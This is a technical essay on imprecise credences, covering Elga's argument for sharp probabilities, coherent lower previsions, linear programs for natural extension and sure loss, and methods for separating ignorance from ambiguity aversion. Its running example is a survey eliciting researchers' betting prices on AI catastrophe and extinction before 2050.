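The most technical reply is that Elga overlooked a rule that does work. Maximin tells a person to choose the option whose lowest expected gain, over all the probabilities in her range, is the highest. At first sight it tells her to decline both bets, since each could have a negative expected gain. But she knows that the bet on H is coming, so she can work out in advance what she'll do about it:

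| | Lowest expected gain if she accepts the bet on H | Lowest expected gain if she declines it |
|---|---|---|
| She accepted the bet against H | 5 | −5 |
| She declined the bet against H | −7.5 | 0 |

If she accepts the bet against H, she will also accept the bet on H, and if she declines one, she will decline the other. Her choice at the start is therefore between 5 and 0, so she accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, concedes that maximin escapes his criticism but points out that it sometimes requires people to pay to avoid learning something relevant.

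Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, proves the result under explicit assumptions, including that the agent is certain she will choose rationally later and remember what she did. He also shows that several more permissive rules fail the same test. One of them, close to Levi's, allows any option that is best according to at least one probability in the range. He objects that Elga gives no argument for his main premise, that declining both gambles is irrational, and only invites readers to agree. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that Elga's assumptions are too strong. Chandler's objection to the premise is fair but doesn't help much, since turning down a sure gain of 5 for nothing looks foolish even without an argument.

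Mahtani has a more damaging objection to the maximin reply, though she thinks Elga's view has drawbacks too. She argues that the reply works only if people can predict what they'll do when the bet on H is offered. People with unsettled opinions typically can't, because they decide on a whim at prices inside their range. If they could predict all their choices from a rule, it would be hard to say what was unsettled about those choices.

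This fits B well. Suppose B followed maximin with a range from 2% to 20%. At a price of 10, the lowest expected gain is −8 from buying and −10 from selling, against 0 from doing nothing. B would firmly reject both trades and would not need the answer "undecided". So maximin disproves Elga's claim that no rule works, but it describes a cautious person with a fixed policy, which B is not.

Mahtani thinks the planning and sequence proposals are still serious contenders. Both allow B to waver over isolated offers but require B to consider the two bets together when they obviously belong together. Elga's objection still stands, so his opponents must accept that the right response to a bet can depend on a bet that is already over. That seems tolerable. Declining both bets is foolish because of how they combine, so it isn't surprising that we have to look at the pair to see it. Elga's alternative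 is harder to accept. Almost everyone wavers over some bets, and Mahtani argues that Elga's view makes all of them irrational in the ordinary sense of the word, when the only clearly foolish thing is to turn down the guaranteed 5.

Mahtani accepts Sarah Moss's point that someone who changes her mind between the bets can reasonably decline both. This exception matters for long surveys, because a researcher who answers the buying questions in March and the selling questions in May may have changed her mind in between.

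Elga's argument therefore doesn't show that B's answers are unreasonable, as long as each offer is separate. The model question stipulates this, so B never gives up a certain gain of 5. Part of the problem would return if the survey paid out on one randomly chosen offer. If it picked the purchase at 5 or the sale at 10 with equal chances, accepting both would give B an expected gain of 2.5 whether or not E happens.

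The survey can also use Elga's pair as a test by offering B both trades as a package, so that B buys one ticket at 5 and sells one at 10. Anyone who understands the offer and doesn't object to the bet should accept it. If B is undecided about each trade but immediately accepts the package, B's indecision is much less likely to be due to carelessness.

### Is a best guess always available?

Showing that B is allowed to have a range is weaker than showing that the evidence requires one. Elga gives an example that supports his opponents. A stranger on the street takes a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 18%, 54% or 91%, seems arbitrary, and a faster brain wouldn't help, because the evidence doesn't favor any one number.

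Anthony DiGiovanni, who writes about doing good when the consequences of our actions are largely unforeseeable, applies this kind of reasoning to unprecedented events. He argues that with something like advanced AI we are unaware of many of the possibilities, whereas with the bag we at least know what toothpaste is and what it would mean to see more of it. A researcher who wants an exact probability for E has to give some weight to the routes to catastrophe, and some to the safeguards, that nobody has thought of yet. Her evidence doesn't settle whether the weight should be 1% or 10%. If she picks a number anyway, she is claiming to know something she doesn't, so her belief should remain indeterminate.

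DiGiovanni draws a much larger conclusion from this, that there is "no impartial altruistic justification for preferring any action over another". *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, a 2026 forum post by Vasco Grilo with the same title as Elga's paper, quotes this conclusion. Grilo isn't worried by it because he agrees with Elga that probabilities should be exact.

One can accept B's range without going that far. If a safety measure is worth adopting whenever E's probability is above 1%, it's worth adopting at every value from 2% to 20%. If the threshold is 8% instead, B's range doesn't determine whether to adopt it. DiGiovanni's larger conclusion is about an action's total effect on everyone over the whole future. The range for that effect may include very good and very bad results, so the conclusion doesn't follow from a wide range for E alone.

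Precise Bayesians hold that a rational person has an exact probability for everything, and they would reply that B can always make a best guess. If B had to take one side of the ticket at 10, B would choose one, and we could vary the price to find where B switches sides. On this view, the resulting number may be rough, but it is the best summary of what B knows, and B needs a number to act. Elga says the same evidence may allow several exact probabilities, so a precise Bayesian can let B choose 5% and a colleague choose 12% without calling either of them irrational.

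This is right that B can always produce a number, but it is harder to find a method for producing a good one. The traditional suggestion is to treat all possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one over another, and Chandler explains why this fails. Suppose a researcher knows only that some ability of AI systems doubles every one to two years. If she treats every doubling time as equally likely, there's a 50% chance that it is less than 18 months. But with the same information, she could just as well treat every speed as equally likely, from half a doubling per year to one doubling per year. A doubling time of 18 months is a speed of two-thirds of a doubling per year, and faster speeds make up two-thirds of the range, so the chance would then be 67%.

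Searching for the price at which B changes sides has the problem that Mahtani describes. If B decides on a whim at 5 and 10, B may change sides at 6 today and at 14 next week. The precise Bayesian can call 6 B's best guess today, but someone who reads it in a report will assume that B will still hold that opinion next week.

A survey can avoid taking sides by collecting both kinds of answer. B first responds to each offer with "undecided" allowed. At the end, B returns to the prices at which B was undecided and says whether B would buy or sell if B had to do one. If B would buy at 5 and sell at 10, B's best guess is between 5% and 10%. This is reported next to the range but isn't used to narrow it. A week later, B answers the forced questions again. If researchers who were undecided keep making the same choices, that would be some evidence for the precise Bayesian's view, though a few of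 them may just be following a rule or remembering their earlier answers. If most of them switch, their best guesses aren't very reliable.

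## Computing probability bounds from the answers

We can read B's bounds for E directly from the price list because every question was about the same ticket. This stops working once a survey also asks about parts of E, such as human extinction. B's answers about extinction limit what B can consistently say about E, so we have to compute the bounds from all the answers together.

Let X be the outcome that AI drives humanity extinct before 2050, L a catastrophe that satisfies E but leaves survivors, and N neither of these. Exactly one of the three will happen, and E is X or L. Suppose B has accepted these gambles:

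| B's answer | Result if X | Result if L | Result if N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on E at 2 | +98 | +98 | −2 |
| Sells a ticket on E at 20 | −80 | −80 | +20 |
| Accepts the L-against-X gamble | −4 | +1 | 0 |

The L-against-X gamble wins 1 if L happens and loses 4 if X happens, so it suits someone who thinks L is at least four times as likely as X. The model question's assumptions that both sides pay in full and that a cent keeps its value must also apply to this gamble. Otherwise B could accept it only because nobody can collect the 4 after extinction.

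### Accepted, rejected and unresolved gambles

Quaeghebeur, de Cooman and Hermans (2012), in *Accept & Reject Statement-Based Uncertainty Models*, give general rules for drawing conclusions from such answers. In their framework, rejecting a gamble means considering it unreasonable to accept. A gamble that a person neither accepts nor rejects is unresolved. The gambles at 5 and 10, on which B was undecided, therefore have the same status as gambles that B was never offered.

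Let A be the set of gambles a person accepts and R the set she rejects. The framework has four axioms:

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No Confusion | She doesn't both accept and reject the same gamble. | $A \cap R = \varnothing$ |
| Deductive Closure | If she accepts a gamble, she accepts it at any stake. If she accepts two gambles, she accepts them together. | $f, g \in A,\ \lambda > 0 \Rightarrow \lambda f \in A,\ f + g \in A$ |
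| No Limbo | She rejects any gamble that, together with ones she accepts, would amount to one she rejects. | $r \in R,\ g \in A,\ \lambda > 0 \Rightarrow \lambda r - g \in R$ |
| Indifference to Status Quo | She accepts the gamble that pays nothing in every outcome. | $0 \in A$ |

Deductive Closure requires infinitely many answers, so no respondent's own answers satisfy it. The analyst therefore starts from the answers and adds whatever the axioms require. The analyst can also add gambles on which everyone should agree. Here, we assume that everyone accepts a gamble that can't lose and rejects one that loses in every outcome.

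Many rejections add no information. B's rejection of buying a ticket on E at 50, for example, follows from B's acceptance of selling one at 20, since doing both would lose 30 for certain. B's rejection of buying at 20 adds a little, because someone who sells at 20 might be indifferent at that price, and the rejection shows that B isn't.

Rejections inside B's range add much more. Take a colleague who accepts the same three gambles as B but firmly rejects buying a ticket on E at 10, where B is undecided. The survey now offers both of them a ticket on X at 3. Five of these tickets, plus the L-against-X gamble at stakes of 100 and 400, have the following results:

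| | Result if X | Result if L | Result if N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tickets on X at 3 | +485 | −15 | −15 |
| L-against-X at stakes of 100 and 400 | −400 | +100 | 0 |
| Total | +85 | +85 | −15 |

The total is the same as for buying a ticket on E at 15, so anyone who buys the ticket on X at 3 is willing to buy the ticket on E at 15, and certainly at 10. If B buys the ticket on X at 3, that settles a question B had left open, but the colleague would contradict herself by buying it. By the same arithmetic, she must reject the ticket on X at any price of 2 or more, whereas B can consistently buy it at any price below 4.

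Rejecting a gamble doesn't count as accepting the opposite gamble. Quaeghebeur and colleagues mention someone who rejects every gamble whose largest gain is less than twice its largest loss, so she rejects both sides of an even bet.

Lower and upper previsions can't represent this kind of caution. B and the colleague have the same computed bounds for E, 2% and 20%, although the colleague has ruled out something that B hasn't. Quaeghebeur and colleagues prove that converting answers into lower previsions never adds information and may lose some of the rejections. Survey organizers should therefore publish the answers along with the bounds.

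### B's bounds for extinction

Let P(X) and P(L) be the probabilities of X and L. They add up to the probability of E, which B's purchase and sale put between 0.02 and 0.20. B also accepted the L-against-X gamble, so its expected payoff can't be negative:

$$P(L) - 4\,P(X) \ge 0$$

This means that X accounts for at most a fifth of the probability of E and L for at least four fifths. P(X) is therefore at most a fifth of 0.20, and it can be as low as 0 because none of B's answers prevents that. P(L) is at least four fifths of 0.02, and it reaches 0.20 if P(X) is 0:

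$$0 \le P(X) \le 0.04 \qquad\qquad 0.016 \le P(L) \le 0.20$$

B's answers thus put the risk of extinction at no more than 4%, although no question asked for its probability.

We can also derive these bounds from trades, without mentioning probabilities. Suppose B sells a fifth of a ticket on E for 4, which is the same rate as 20 for a whole ticket, and takes the L-against-X gamble at stakes of 20 and 80:

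| | Result if X | Result if L | Result if N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of a ticket on E, sold for 4 | −16 | −16 | +4 |
| L-against-X at stakes of 20 and 80 | −80 | +20 | 0 |
| Total | −96 | +4 | +4 |

The total is what B would get from selling a ticket on X for 4. Similarly, buying four fifths of a ticket on E for 1.6 and taking the L-against-X gamble at stakes of 20 and 80 has the same payoffs as buying a ticket on L for 1.6.

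### Natural extension as a linear program

The natural extension of B's answers consists of the bounds on a new gamble that follow from the gambles B has accepted, and nothing more. With more questions or more outcomes, finding the right combination of trades by hand soon becomes impractical, but a computer can do it. Let $g_1, \dots, g_n$ be the accepted gambles and f the new one, and write f(ω) for what f pays in outcome ω. The lower prevision of f is

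$$\underline{P}(f) = \max\ \alpha \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\omega) - \alpha \ \ge\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, g_i(\omega) \ \text{ for every } \omega, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

α is a price, and f(ω) − α is what B gets in outcome ω from buying f at that price. The numbers λ are the stakes at which B takes each accepted gamble. The program finds the highest price at which buying f is at least as good, in every outcome, as some bundle of gambles that B has accepted. The program is linear because the unknowns α and λ are only multiplied by fixed numbers and added. Standard software solves a program of this size almost instantly.

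De Cooman and colleagues give a second formula, which takes the lowest expected payoff of f over the credal set. This is a linear program too, with the probabilities as the unknowns:

$$\underline{P}(f) = \min \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) f(\omega) \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{\omega} p(\omega)\, g_i(\omega) \ge 0 \ \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) = 1, \quad p(\omega) \ge 0$$

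Both programs give the same number as long as the answers don't contradict one another. The version with stakes also shows which of B's answers produce the bound, and the version with probabilities gives a distribution that reaches it. We find an upper prevision by applying either program to −f and reversing the sign of the result.

B's credal set is a four-sided region, and every expected payoff is lowest at one of its corners and highest at another:

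| Corner | P(X) | P(L) | P(E) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, no extinction | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Low risk, as much extinction as possible | 0.004 | 0.016 | 0.02 |
| High risk, no extinction | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| High risk, as much extinction as possible | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

Suppose a government regards extinction as ten times as bad as a catastrophe with survivors and wants bounds on a gamble that pays 1,000 if X and 100 if L. The expected payoffs at the four corners are 2, 5.6, 20 and 56, so the lower prevision is 2 and the upper prevision is 56. This range is proportionally wider than the range for E because B's answers do not determine how much of the risk is extinction.

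### Coherence

Suppose the survey asks B directly for the lowest price at which B would sell a ticket on X, and B says 10. This answer avoids sure loss but isn't coherent, because B's other answers already imply that B would sell at 4. De Cooman and colleagues show that prices that avoid sure loss are coherent exactly when the natural extension leaves them unchanged. Here it replaces 10 with 4. Firmly rejecting a sale at 5 would have conflicted with the earlier answers, but B may have said 10 only because B didn't notice what those answers implied.

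For someone who has a buying price for every gamble, Zaffalon and Miranda (2009), in *Conservative Inference Rule for Uncertain Reasoning under Incompleteness*, reduce coherence to three conditions. The price of a gamble is at least its worst payoff, it rises in proportion to the stake, and the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices:

$$\underline{P}(f) \ge \min f, \qquad \underline{P}(\lambda f) = \lambda \underline{P}(f)\ \text{ for } \lambda > 0, \qquad \underline{P}(f+g) \ge \underline{P}(f) + \underline{P}(g)$$

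B's buying prices for tickets on X and L are 0 and 1.6, which add up to less than B's buying price of 2 for a ticket on E. B's selling prices for X and L are 4 and 20, which add up to more than B's selling price of 20 for E. Adding B's upper probabilities for X and L would therefore give 24% for E, instead of the correct 20%.

*Characterizing the Set of Coherent Lower Previsions* (2012) shows that a finite list of linear conditions is enough to test for coherence when there are finitely many outcomes and gambles. If a survey asks everyone to name prices for the same few gambles, its designers can build these conditions into the form so that it flags conflicting prices while the respondent is still there.

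### What the separate ranges leave out

B's ranges for X (0% to 4%) and L (1.6% to 20%) overlap, but B's answers still imply that L is more likely. B accepted the L-against-X gamble, and every distribution in B's credal set makes L at least four times as likely as X.

De Cooman and Zaffalon compare two gambles by the price a person would pay to exchange one for the other. She prefers a ticket on L to a ticket on X if the lower prevision of the L ticket minus the X ticket is positive. For B, this difference is smallest at the corner where P(L) is 0.016 and P(X) is 0.004, and its value there is 1.2. B would therefore pay up to 1.2 to exchange a ticket on X for one on L. Someone who had only the separate ranges for P(L) and P(X) would also have to consider the case where P(L) is 0.016 and P(X) is 0.04, and couldn't tell which ticket B prefers.

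This is why a theory of lower and upper bounds needs more than the probabilities of events. Exact probabilities determine the expected payoff of every gamble, but De Cooman and colleagues point out that lower probabilities are usually compatible with infinitely many sets of prices for other gambles. Miranda describes three ways to represent a coherent opinion in *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*: as prices for gambles, as a set of distributions, or as a set of gambles the person finds desirable. Any of these would preserve what B thinks about X and L. The shortest for a survey to publish would be the four corners of B's credal set.

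### Finding a contradiction

Now suppose B also buys a ticket on X at 5. Nothing is odd about this answer alone, but it allows someone to make the following trades with B:

| Trade | Result if X | Result if L | Result if N |
|---|---|---|---|
| B sells one ticket on E at 20 | −80 | −80 | +20 |
| B takes the L-against-X gamble once, at stakes of 100 and 400 | −400 | +100 | 0 |
| B buys five tickets on X at 5 | +475 | −25 | −25 |
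| Total | −5 | −5 | −5 |

B loses 5 whatever happens. A person's accepted gambles avoid sure loss if no such combination exists, or in symbols, if

$$\max_{\omega} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, g_i(\omega) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } \lambda_i \ge 0$$

The sale and the L-against-X gamble require P(X) to be at most 0.04, and the purchase requires it to be at least 0.05. No distribution satisfies both, so B's credal set is empty.

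Anyone reading through B's answers could easily miss this, because the contradiction needs all three. Any two of them are consistent. A linear program finds it by looking for the smallest total stakes that make B lose at least 5 in every outcome:

$$\min \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i\, g_i(\omega) \le -5 \ \text{ for every } \omega, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

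For B, the solution is a stake of 1 for selling the ticket on E, 100 for the L-against-X gamble, 5 for the tickets on X and 0 for buying the ticket on E at 2, so the purchase at 2 plays no part in the contradiction. The loss of 5 is arbitrary, and setting it to 1 would divide every stake by five. If a respondent's answers are consistent, the program has no solution. With three outcomes, three answers are always enough to expose a sure loss, however many questions the survey asks.

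Each firmly rejected gamble needs a separate check, in which a linear program tests whether some bundle of accepted gambles is no better than the rejected one in any outcome. If so, the person has in effect accepted the gamble she rejected. Quaeghebeur and colleagues prove that this check finds every possible conflict between acceptances and rejections.

These checks have to come before computing any bounds. If B's answers allow a sure loss, the program for the natural extension has no maximum, because buying a ticket on X at any price is better than taking a large enough multiple of the losing bundle. B would then seem willing to pay any price for the ticket, even a million.

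The contradiction remains even if B objects that accepting a gamble with stakes of 1 and 4 doesn't mean accepting it with stakes of 100 and 400. That is a fair complaint about Deductive Closure, which assumes that the value of money is linear. But we can divide everything by 100, so that B sells a hundredth of a ticket on E, takes the L-against-X gamble as offered, buys a twentieth of a ticket on X, and still loses 0.05 in every outcome.

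### Asking B or repairing the answers

Removing any one of the three answers ends the sure loss, but the resulting bounds depend heavily on which one goes:

| Answer removed | Range for X | Range for L | Range for E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a ticket on X at 5 | 0% to 4% | 1.6% to 20% | 2% to 20% |
| Sells a ticket on E at 20 (but still sells at 50) | 5% to 10% | 20% to 45% | 25% to 50% |
| Accepts the L-against-X gamble | 5% to 20% | 0% to 15% | 5% to 20% |

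Quaeghebeur and colleagues describe ways to remove conflicts automatically, such as dropping the acceptance, the rejection or both when someone has accepted and rejected the same gamble. They add that the sources of a conflict should ideally be investigated, which in a survey means asking the respondent. An analyst who instead picked a row of the table would be deciding whether B's lower probability of extinction is 0% or 5%.

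The form could show B the message, "Your earlier answers amount to selling a ticket on extinction at 4, and you have now agreed to buy one at 5." This is easier to follow than a bundle with stakes of 100 and 400, but it makes the latest answer look like the mistake, and B may change it just to get rid of the message. It would be better to show all three answers in random order and ask which B would like to change. B may decide that the answer to the L-against-X gamble was the mistake, since a ratio of four to one is harder to judge than a price. The survey should also keep the original answers and report how many people had to revise theirs.

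If the analyst notices the contradiction only after B has left, B's firm rejections can help identify the mistaken answer. Buying five tickets on X at 5 and taking the L-against-X gamble at stakes of 100 and 400 amounts to buying a ticket on E at 25. But B rejected buying that ticket at 20, so B's answers would conflict even without the sale. The purchase of the ticket on X and the L-against-X gamble are therefore the likelier mistakes. Removing one gives a range for E of 2% to 20%, and removing the other gives 5% to 20%, so the contradiction has little effect on B's bounds for E. The analyst can report 2% to 20% for E and 0% to 20% for X, with a note that B's answers about extinction conflict.

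The alternative is to keep every answer and relax one of the prices. In *Characterizing coherence, correcting incoherence*, Quaeghebeur formulates the correction of incoherent prices as a linear program with several objectives. However, different changes can remove the same conflict. In B's case, the sure loss disappears if B buys the ticket on X at 4 instead of 5, sells the ticket on E at 25 instead of 20, or stands to lose 3 instead of 4 in the L-against-X gamble.

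Relaxing a price by the smallest amount can seriously misrepresent B. If we reduce the price of the ticket on X to 4, only one distribution fits all the answers, with 4% for X, 16% for L and 80% for N. Each of the other two changes also leaves a single distribution. The smallest change only just makes the answers consistent, so it tends to leave little or no range. B, who couldn't decide about a ticket on E at 5 or 10, would appear in the results with an exact probability of 20% or 25%. Dropping an answer discards more of what B said, but it doesn't attribute to B a firm opinion that B never expressed.

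### Why the computed bounds can be too wide

Natural extension commits B to nothing beyond what the answers imply, so the computed range is only as narrow as the questions allow. Suppose that B, after enough thought, would buy a ticket on E at 4 or less and sell it at 12 or more. Suppose too that B is sure that extinction makes up between a twentieth and a tenth of the risk of E. All the answers in the first table fit this opinion, as does B's indecision at 5 and 10, but the computed ranges are much wider than the real ones:

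| Outcome | Computed range | B's real range |
|---|---|---|
| E | 2% to 20% | 4% to 12% |
| X | 0% to 4% | 0.2% to 1.2% |
| L | 1.6% to 20% | 3.6% to 11.4% |

The computed range for E is too wide because the survey offered no prices between 2 and 5 or between 10 and 20. The range for X is four times as wide as it should be, partly for the same reason and partly because only one survey question separates X from L. Its lower bound is 0% because none of the gambles offered paid more after extinction than after a catastrophe with survivors, so the bound doesn't mean that B thinks extinction may be impossible. If the survey had also offered a gamble that wins 19 if X and loses 1 if L, B would have accepted, and the computed lower bound for X would have risen to 0.1%.

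B's undecided answers help show how much of the width could be due to missing questions. Buying five tickets on X at 1 and taking the L-against-X gamble at stakes of 100 and 400 amounts to buying a ticket on E at 5. B was undecided about buying that ticket, so B presumably wouldn't buy a ticket on X at 1 either, and B's real lower probability for X is below 1%. The real upper probability for X could be anywhere from almost 0% to 4%, so the next question should be whether B would sell a ticket on X at 1 or 2.

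Each further event adds questions of this kind, and respondents' patience will limit the survey long before computing capacity does. In *The CWI World Cup Competition*, Quaeghebeur, Wesseling and colleagues (2017) tested an interface for stating acceptable gambles on three outcomes, the same number as in B's example. Participants used it to bet on matches in the 2014 football World Cup, and said the procedure would be easier if the interface were more usable and transparent. If people need help to describe their opinion of a football match, a survey about X, L and N probably can't ask for much more than a few prices per event.

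A researcher who answers two questions about extinction will usually have a wider computed probability range than one who answers 20, even if they hold the same opinion. To compare how settled researchers' opinions are, a survey should offer everyone the same gambles, or at least search the same grid of prices for each person.

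## Telling ignorance from caution, and rewarding honest answers

The bounds computed from B's answers are B's lower and upper probability only if B accepts every trade B considers favourable. Many people want a safety margin, so they offer less to buy a gamble than they ask to sell it, even when they know the odds exactly. Some of the gap between B's two prices may therefore come from caution rather than an unsettled opinion about AI.

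### How caution widens a range

Loss aversion means that a loss weighs more heavily with a person than an equal gain. Suppose a colleague of B's gives E a probability of exactly 7% and counts every loss double. She buys a ticket at price x if

$$0.07\,(100 - x) \ \ge\ 2 \times 0.93\,x$$

which holds up to a price of 3.6. She sells at price y if 0.93y is at least 2 × 0.07(100 − y), which takes a price of 13.1 or more. Offered the nine prices of the grid, she buys at 2 but not at 5, and sells at 20 but not at 10. B makes exactly the same trades. The colleague would firmly reject the offers at 5 and 10, whereas B is undecided, but people may not use those two answers in the same way.

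The endowment effect is a tendency to value a thing more once you own it. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler published in 1990, people who had just received a coffee mug wanted about twice as much money for it as others were willing to pay. If a survey gave researchers a free ticket on E and asked what they would sell it for, someone with an exact probability of 10% might want 20 instead of 10. The model question avoids this because the seller issues a new ticket rather than selling one she already owns. Loss aversion still applies to her, since she may have to pay out 100.

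Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds at the same best-guess probability. Daniel Ellsberg described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. You name a colour, draw a ball and win if the colours match. Many people prefer the known urn whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn explains this, because someone who thinks red has less than a 50% chance there must think black has more, and should then prefer that urn when she names black.

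Such a person might pay 50 for a ticket on either colour from the known urn but only 40 for one from the unknown urn. Buying a ticket on black at 40 is the same deal as selling one on red at 60, so her range for red is 40% to 60%. But she may be settled on 50% and offer 10 less because she dislikes not knowing the odds. Similarly, if she gives E a probability of exactly 10% and takes off 3 for the same reason, she buys a ticket on E at 7 and sells one at 13.

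She may also worry that whoever makes the offer knows more than she does. Suppose she gives E a probability of exactly 10%, but thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the other side knows what will happen and trades only when certain to win. An offer to sell her a ticket then suggests that E won't happen and lowers her probability to 8.2%. An offer to buy one raises it to 12.2%. She therefore buys at 8.2 or less and sells at 12.2 or more. If she were sure that the other side knew, no price would be safe and her range would be 0% to 100%. A researcher might suspect that the organisers have seen unpublished test results, even though nobody knows whether E will happen. Organisers can deal with most of this worry by letting a computer choose the prices at random and telling respondents so.

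### Checking against known odds

The simplest test for caution is to offer the same gambles on an urn with known odds. Here the urn has 7 red balls out of 100, and the ticket pays 100 if someone draws a red one:

| Researcher | Ticket on a red ball | Ticket on E |
|---|---|---|
| B | buys at 5, sells at 10 | buys at 2, sells at 20 |
| Colleague who counts losses double | buys at 2, sells at 20 | buys at 2, sells at 20 |

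B's prices for the urn are the closest on the grid to the true value of 7, so general caution doesn't explain B's wider gap for E. The colleague's gap is the same for both tickets, so her answers aren't evidence that her opinion of E is unsettled.

A mixed case is more likely. Suppose B's answers about the urn had shown that B counts losses double too. Buying a ticket on E at 2 would then require 98p to be at least 2 × 2(1 − p), so p would have to be at least 3.9%. Selling at 20 would require 20(1 − p) to be at least 2 × 80p, so p would have to be at most 11.1%. B's range would shrink from 18 percentage points to about 7.

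The share of red balls in the urn must roughly match the respondent's probability for E. With 50 red balls, the colleague would buy at 33 and sell at 67, a gap of about 33 points, compared with less than 10 points when there are 7. A researcher who used a coin toss as the control would wrongly conclude that caution explained all of B's gap.

Gambles on an urn with known odds can't reveal ambiguity aversion, because the odds aren't ambiguous, or fear of a better-informed trader, because nobody can know which ball will come out. If prices are random and B still has a much wider gap for E than for the urn, the difference could be due to an unsettled opinion, ambiguity aversion or both. The students in Cettolin and Riedl's study often avoided choosing when the odds were unknown but rarely when they were known, which fits either explanation.

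### Matching an event with a partly unknown urn

Abdellaoui and colleagues developed a method for separating ignorance from caution without using prices. People choose between tickets that win the same prize or nothing. Because they can't lose money, loss aversion has little effect on their choices.

The method assumes that a person judges a ticket by the lower and upper probability of winning, and that raising the lower probability always makes the ticket better. In the main version, she gives the lower probability a weight α and the upper one the remaining weight:

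$$\text{value of the ticket} = \big(\alpha \times \text{lower probability} + (1-\alpha) \times \text{upper probability}\big) \times \text{value of the prize}$$

A higher α means more caution. At α = 1 she considers only the worst case, and with any α above ½ she prefers the known urn in Ellsberg's example.

Ordinary urn questions can't be used to determine both her range and her α. Suppose a bag contains 100 green and yellow chips, and four earlier draws produced one green chip and three yellow ones. She values a ticket on yellow as highly as a ticket on red from a known urn with 66 red balls, and a ticket on green as highly as one with 26. These answers fit a range of 50% to 90% for yellow if α is 0.6, but they also fit a range of 65% to 75% if α is 0.9. Both fit because two answers aren't enough to determine three unknowns, the two bounds and α.

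To solve this, Abdellaoui and colleagues make the urn partly unknown as well. For example, the person might be told that an urn of 100 red and blue balls has at least 50 red and at least 10 blue, but not the colours of the rest, so the probability of drawing red is between 50% and 90%. The researchers look for an urn that makes the person indifferent between the two tickets in each of two pairs. In the first pair, one ticket pays if the event happens and the other pays if the ball is red. In the second, one pays if the event doesn't happen and the other pays if the ball is blue.

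Write [l, u] for her range for the event and [x, y] for the urn's range for red. The two indifferences give

$$\alpha x + (1-\alpha)y = \alpha l + (1-\alpha)u$$

$$\alpha(1-y) + (1-\alpha)(1-x) = \alpha(1-u) + (1-\alpha)(1-l)$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives x + y = l + u, so the ranges have the same midpoint. Adding them gives (2α − 1)(y − x) = (2α − 1)(u − l), so the ranges also have the same width unless α is ½. The urn's range is therefore the same as hers, and we don't need to know α to find it.

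The search for this urn works like bisection in two dimensions. For each urn, the person makes two choices, and the computer uses them to decide which urn comes next. The table assumes that α is above ½:

| Event or red? | Against the event or blue? | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Red | Blue | her range contains the urn's range |
| Event | Against the event | the urn's range contains hers |
| Red | Against the event | the urn is too favourable to red |
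| Event | Blue | the urn is too favourable to blue |

When the search ends, she sees a slider with two cursors, one for the minimum number of red balls and one for the minimum number of blue ones. She can move them to check the choices her range implies and correct any that look wrong. The computer then picks one of these choices at random and pays her according to it. If she treats each choice separately, she can't earn more by reporting a range other than her true one.

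### What the three experiments found

Abdellaoui and colleagues tested the method on 233 students in France. Each received €10 for taking part and another €20 if the selected ticket won.

| Source of uncertainty | Students | Median of students' average range width |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of a chip from a bag | 101 | 35 points |
| Minimum temperature on a winter day in Paris | 80 | 23 points |
| The same for Sydney | the same 80 | 28 points |
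| A candidate's mark in a maths exam | 52 | 9 points |
| A candidate's mark in a text-summary exam | the same 52 | 14 points |

The bags provide the best evidence that the method measures ignorance. Students knew the results of 4, 20 or 100 earlier draws. When half of those draws had been green, the median width of their ranges was 64 points after 4 draws, 48 after 20 and 10 after 100. When a quarter had been green, the median width fell from 48 to 33 to 10. A general dislike of unknown odds wouldn't disappear as the number of draws grows. Of the 101 students, 94 had a wider range after 4 draws than after 100.

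The results for the other sources were less clear. Students were more certain about the maths exam than about the text summary, which candidates consider less predictable. The difference between Paris and Sydney could be due to chance. Some students contradicted themselves about the temperatures, for example by giving a minimum of 2°C or less a higher probability than a minimum of 5°C or less. Such contradictions were rare in the exam experiment, which ended each set of questions with a screen showing all the student's ranges together.

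Nearly every student had an average width above zero, but this is weaker evidence of imprecision than it seems. A mistake can widen an exact probability into a range but can't make a range's width negative, so errors push the average up. However, Abdellaoui and colleagues report that the limited precision of their procedure doesn't explain the widths they found, and the search is designed to favour exact probabilities in unclear cases.

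Students in the temperature experiment also answered ordinary urn questions, and the median α estimated from their answers was 0.80. If B has a range of 2% to 20% and an α of 0.8, B will be indifferent between a ticket on E and a known urn with 5.6% red balls. For a ticket against E, the matching share is 83.6%. Reading these answers as B's bounds would give a range of 5.6% to 16.4%, which is too narrow. So attitudes to unknown odds can also make a person look more settled than she is.

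The ranges students stated directly were similar overall to those from the choice method, but a closer comparison weakens the case for simply asking people. After 100 draws, half of them green, the median width was 10 points with the choice method and 50 points when students stated a range. The correlation between a student's average widths under the two methods was only 0.23. Abdellaoui and colleagues consider this fairly good for identifying people with wide ranges, but using a gamble survey to describe B in particular requires a closer match.

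### Adapting the method to E

B's matching urn for E would contain at least 2 red balls, at least 80 blue ones and 18 of unknown colour. The published search would probably not find it, because it stops once it has located a range to within 15 points, and B's range is only 18 points wide. A version for E would need steps of a point or less, and an urn of 10,000 balls for researchers whose probabilities are well below 1%.

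Nobody can draw the winning ticket before 2050, so the choices would be hypothetical. Abdellaoui and colleagues note that analysts who interview experts often use unpaid bets, and suggest using their method in such interviews. Respondents would also have to suppose that the prize is worth as much after E as before. The original search allows up to 12 urns with two choices each, so a finer search might take more than the 18 questions on the two price lists.

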